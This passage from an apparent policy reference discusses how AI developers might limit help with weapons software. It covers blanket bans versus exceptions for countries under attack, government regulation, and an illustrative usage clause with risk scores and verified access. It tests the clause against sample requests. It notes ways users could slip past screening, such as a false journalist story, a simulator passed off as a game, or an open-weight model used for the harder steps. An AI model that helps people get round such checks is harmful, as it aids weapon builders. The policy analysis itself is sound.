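This objection holds against a rule that blocks easy tasks, such as a parcel drop, which Kimi K3 already does well. It is less convincing against a rule that blocks hard tasks, such as hitting a vehicle moving at road speed, where the best hosted models are far better than Kimi K3. Few civilians need help with that task, so those who do, such as builders of net drones, could be approved individually.

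### What about a country under attack?

A blanket ban, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public policies, treats a volunteer building weapons to defend Ukraine the same way as the Yemeni rocket group.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon similarly worried that safety guardrails could slow a military response in an emergency, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). Its lawyers could also argue that armed forces have their own rules. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms* notes that the US Defense Department must follow the law of armed conflict and review an AI application's legality before authorising its use, duties that don't bind the companies that build and sell AI.

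The argument about emergencies applies mostly to operating a weapon, where a refusal during an attack could get people killed. It is weaker for writing software, because developers usually have time to negotiate a contract or use another tool. But armies in Ukraine change their drone software often, and a small Ukrainian workshop is in no position to negotiate with an American AI company.

A developer could let approved governments and their suppliers do weapons work under separate terms. It would then have to decide which countries are defending themselves, a political judgement that code reviewers are badly placed to make. It would also have to verify that a workshop claiming to be Ukrainian isn't a front for somebody else. A public ban with negotiated exceptions avoids both problems for most users, but it means refusing some people whose cause the developer's staff may support.

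### Should companies decide at all?

Shoker objects to leaving such decisions to rich chief executives, arguing that democracy can't survive on their goodwill. Shoker also thinks AI companies keep their military policies vague on purpose so that their leaders can change course. Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous warfare, for example, could end once its models are reliable enough.

Others want governments to do more. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares sent to the UN secretary-general, urges states to manage dual-use risks through export controls and assessments of new technology. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance by the AI industry won't be enough. They consider this a collective action problem, in which a careful company bears costs that a careless competitor avoids,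 and they want governments to set minimum standards for everyone.

Those standards don't yet exist for a request to write a tracker. Most trackers need no export licence for most customers, and the framework for industry that UNIDIR is developing with the UN human rights office will be voluntary. Its contributors include Microsoft and Hitachi America, which should help make it practical but also lets companies help write their own rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that international talks on military AI face the same danger. Moving the decision to governments would therefore not remove the companies' influence over it.

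A company can't avoid deciding, because letting a model write the code for everyone is also a policy. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, defends companies that set their own limits. In its view, the real test of a company's values comes when customers use its product in ways the company didn't intend, or when a government demands technology that can harm human rights.

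Suppliers also have a direct interest in the answer. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, in SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), expect many military AI products to need constant monitoring and updates from their makers during use. That raises the question of when a company's staff or buildings become lawful targets. Earlier in 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also served civilians.

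These arguments support letting a company choose what it sells until governments set a rule, provided that it publishes its choice clearly enough for customers and legislators to dispute it. They do not give the company final authority.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines a function rule with a knowledge rule. It is an illustration written for this reference, and no developer has adopted it. It covers only conventional weapons. Separate rules would cover surveillance and machines that could hurt people by accident.

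A rule on weapons software could forbid people to use a model to write, adapt or test software if they know, or have clear reason to believe, that it will help a weapon find, follow, reach or strike a target. A weapon would mean any device that someone has built or altered to injure people or destroy property by force, and choosing not to find out would count as knowing. The provider would ask about a project before the model helps to steer a machine into a person, or into a vehicle or aircraft that isn't cooperating, aim or fire a launcher of any kind, recognise military equipment in images, or drop a load on something that moves. It would refuse if the user doesn't answer, if the answer doesn't fit the rest of the project, or if the project includes a warhead, a fuse or a plan to hurt someone. Unless something else in the project points to a weapon, users wouldn't need to explain filming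 a person who has agreed, searching for lost people, counting vehicles, delivering parcels to a fixed spot, landing on a moving platform, making games, or running the office of any lawful business. People who regularly do civilian work that triggers these questions could apply for verified access, and the provider would decide within seven working days, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. Approval would cover the project described, and the ban on helping weapons would still apply.

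Righetti and Boulanin offer a simple way to decide which functions belong in point 2. They suggest rating the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two. Scores up to 3 may need no action, and higher scores call for measures to reduce the risk. Some illustrative ratings are:

Following a person at a distance: 1 × 2 = 2

Dropping a parcel on a fixed spot: 1 × 3 = 3

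Tracking faces with a launcher: 2 × 2 = 4

Catching a drone that tries to escape: 2 × 3 = 6

Another reviewer could easily rate the parcel drop 2 × 3, which would move it into the group that leads to a question. The method can't settle such disagreements, but it makes the developer state them. The developer can change a rating when its investigators find new cases.

Verified access in point 5 borrows from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved security professionals access to models that block fewer requests. It has three tiers with increasingly strict requirements. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Applicants describe their work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. Approved users must still follow the full usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their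 access.

The airport's contractor would fit such a programme fairly well. It could show a contract with the airport and describe the net. In the cyber programme, a company needs separate approval before its staff use their access to do work for customers. The same requirement would make sense here, because the contractor's next customer may want something other than nets.

Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because their work is more likely to be passed on to others. A robotics programme would need the same caution, so a company that builds net drones for both airports and air bases would find it harder to get access.

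### Testing the clause

| Request | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person-follower | Helps at once | A weapon builder gets the same tracker |
| Rescue detector | Helps at once | Somebody uses it to hunt people |
| Vehicle detector, traffic labels | Helps at once | The user retrains it on tanks elsewhere |
| Vehicle detector, tank labels | Asks why | A false reason fits the project |
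| Parcel release | Helps at once, for a fixed spot | The load is a grenade |
| Toy turret | Asks what it fires | The owner changes the launcher later |
| Net-firing drone | Asks, or relies on verified access | The user replaces the net with an explosive |
| Video game missile | Helps at once | The "game" is a test simulator |
| Payroll for an arms maker | Helps at once | Nothing connected with weapons software |

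All the honest users get their software, and only three of the requests lead to a question. The person who wants the tank detector must give a reason, which a reviewer can compare with the account's other activity. If the person claims to be a journalist, a week spent on satellite pictures of a battlefield supports that explanation better than questions about artillery ranges.

Questions don't stop a good liar, but they do produce a record. A false answer may help an investigator later, when a fuse appears in the same project or the user of a linked account gives a different explanation. Asking also inconveniences honest users less than refusing does, if the model remembers the answer across sessions.

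The person-follower remains the largest gap. Under the clause, a weapon builder can get a working tracker without being questioned, because the alternative is to question everyone who films cyclists. The builder loses the model's help at the next step, when the drone has to make contact with an uncooperative target. That loss matters less if the operator is content to hit parked vehicles, which the builder may manage with an open-weight model and some practice.

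The exemption for games is risky because a group like the one in Yemen, which built simulation tools with Claude, could describe its simulator as a game. A reviewer could look for details that players would never notice, such as the exact mass and fuel of a real rocket. But makers of serious flight simulators also care about such details, so some of them would have to answer questions about their hobby or business.

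The clause also rules out some lawful work. Ski resorts sometimes use explosives to set off avalanches before skiers arrive, and a resort that wanted to do this by drone would fail point 3 if its device had a fuse. The developer could add an exception, but each exception gives weapon builders another purpose they can falsely claim. The Ukrainian workshop gets no help either, because point 1 forbids weapons work whatever the cause.

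A student with a second-hand drone gains more from point 4 than from point 5. Anthropic's identity check doesn't accept student cards or employee badges, and even a passport wouldn't show what the drone is for. A student who wants to build a net launcher has to rely on an explanation, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is believable.
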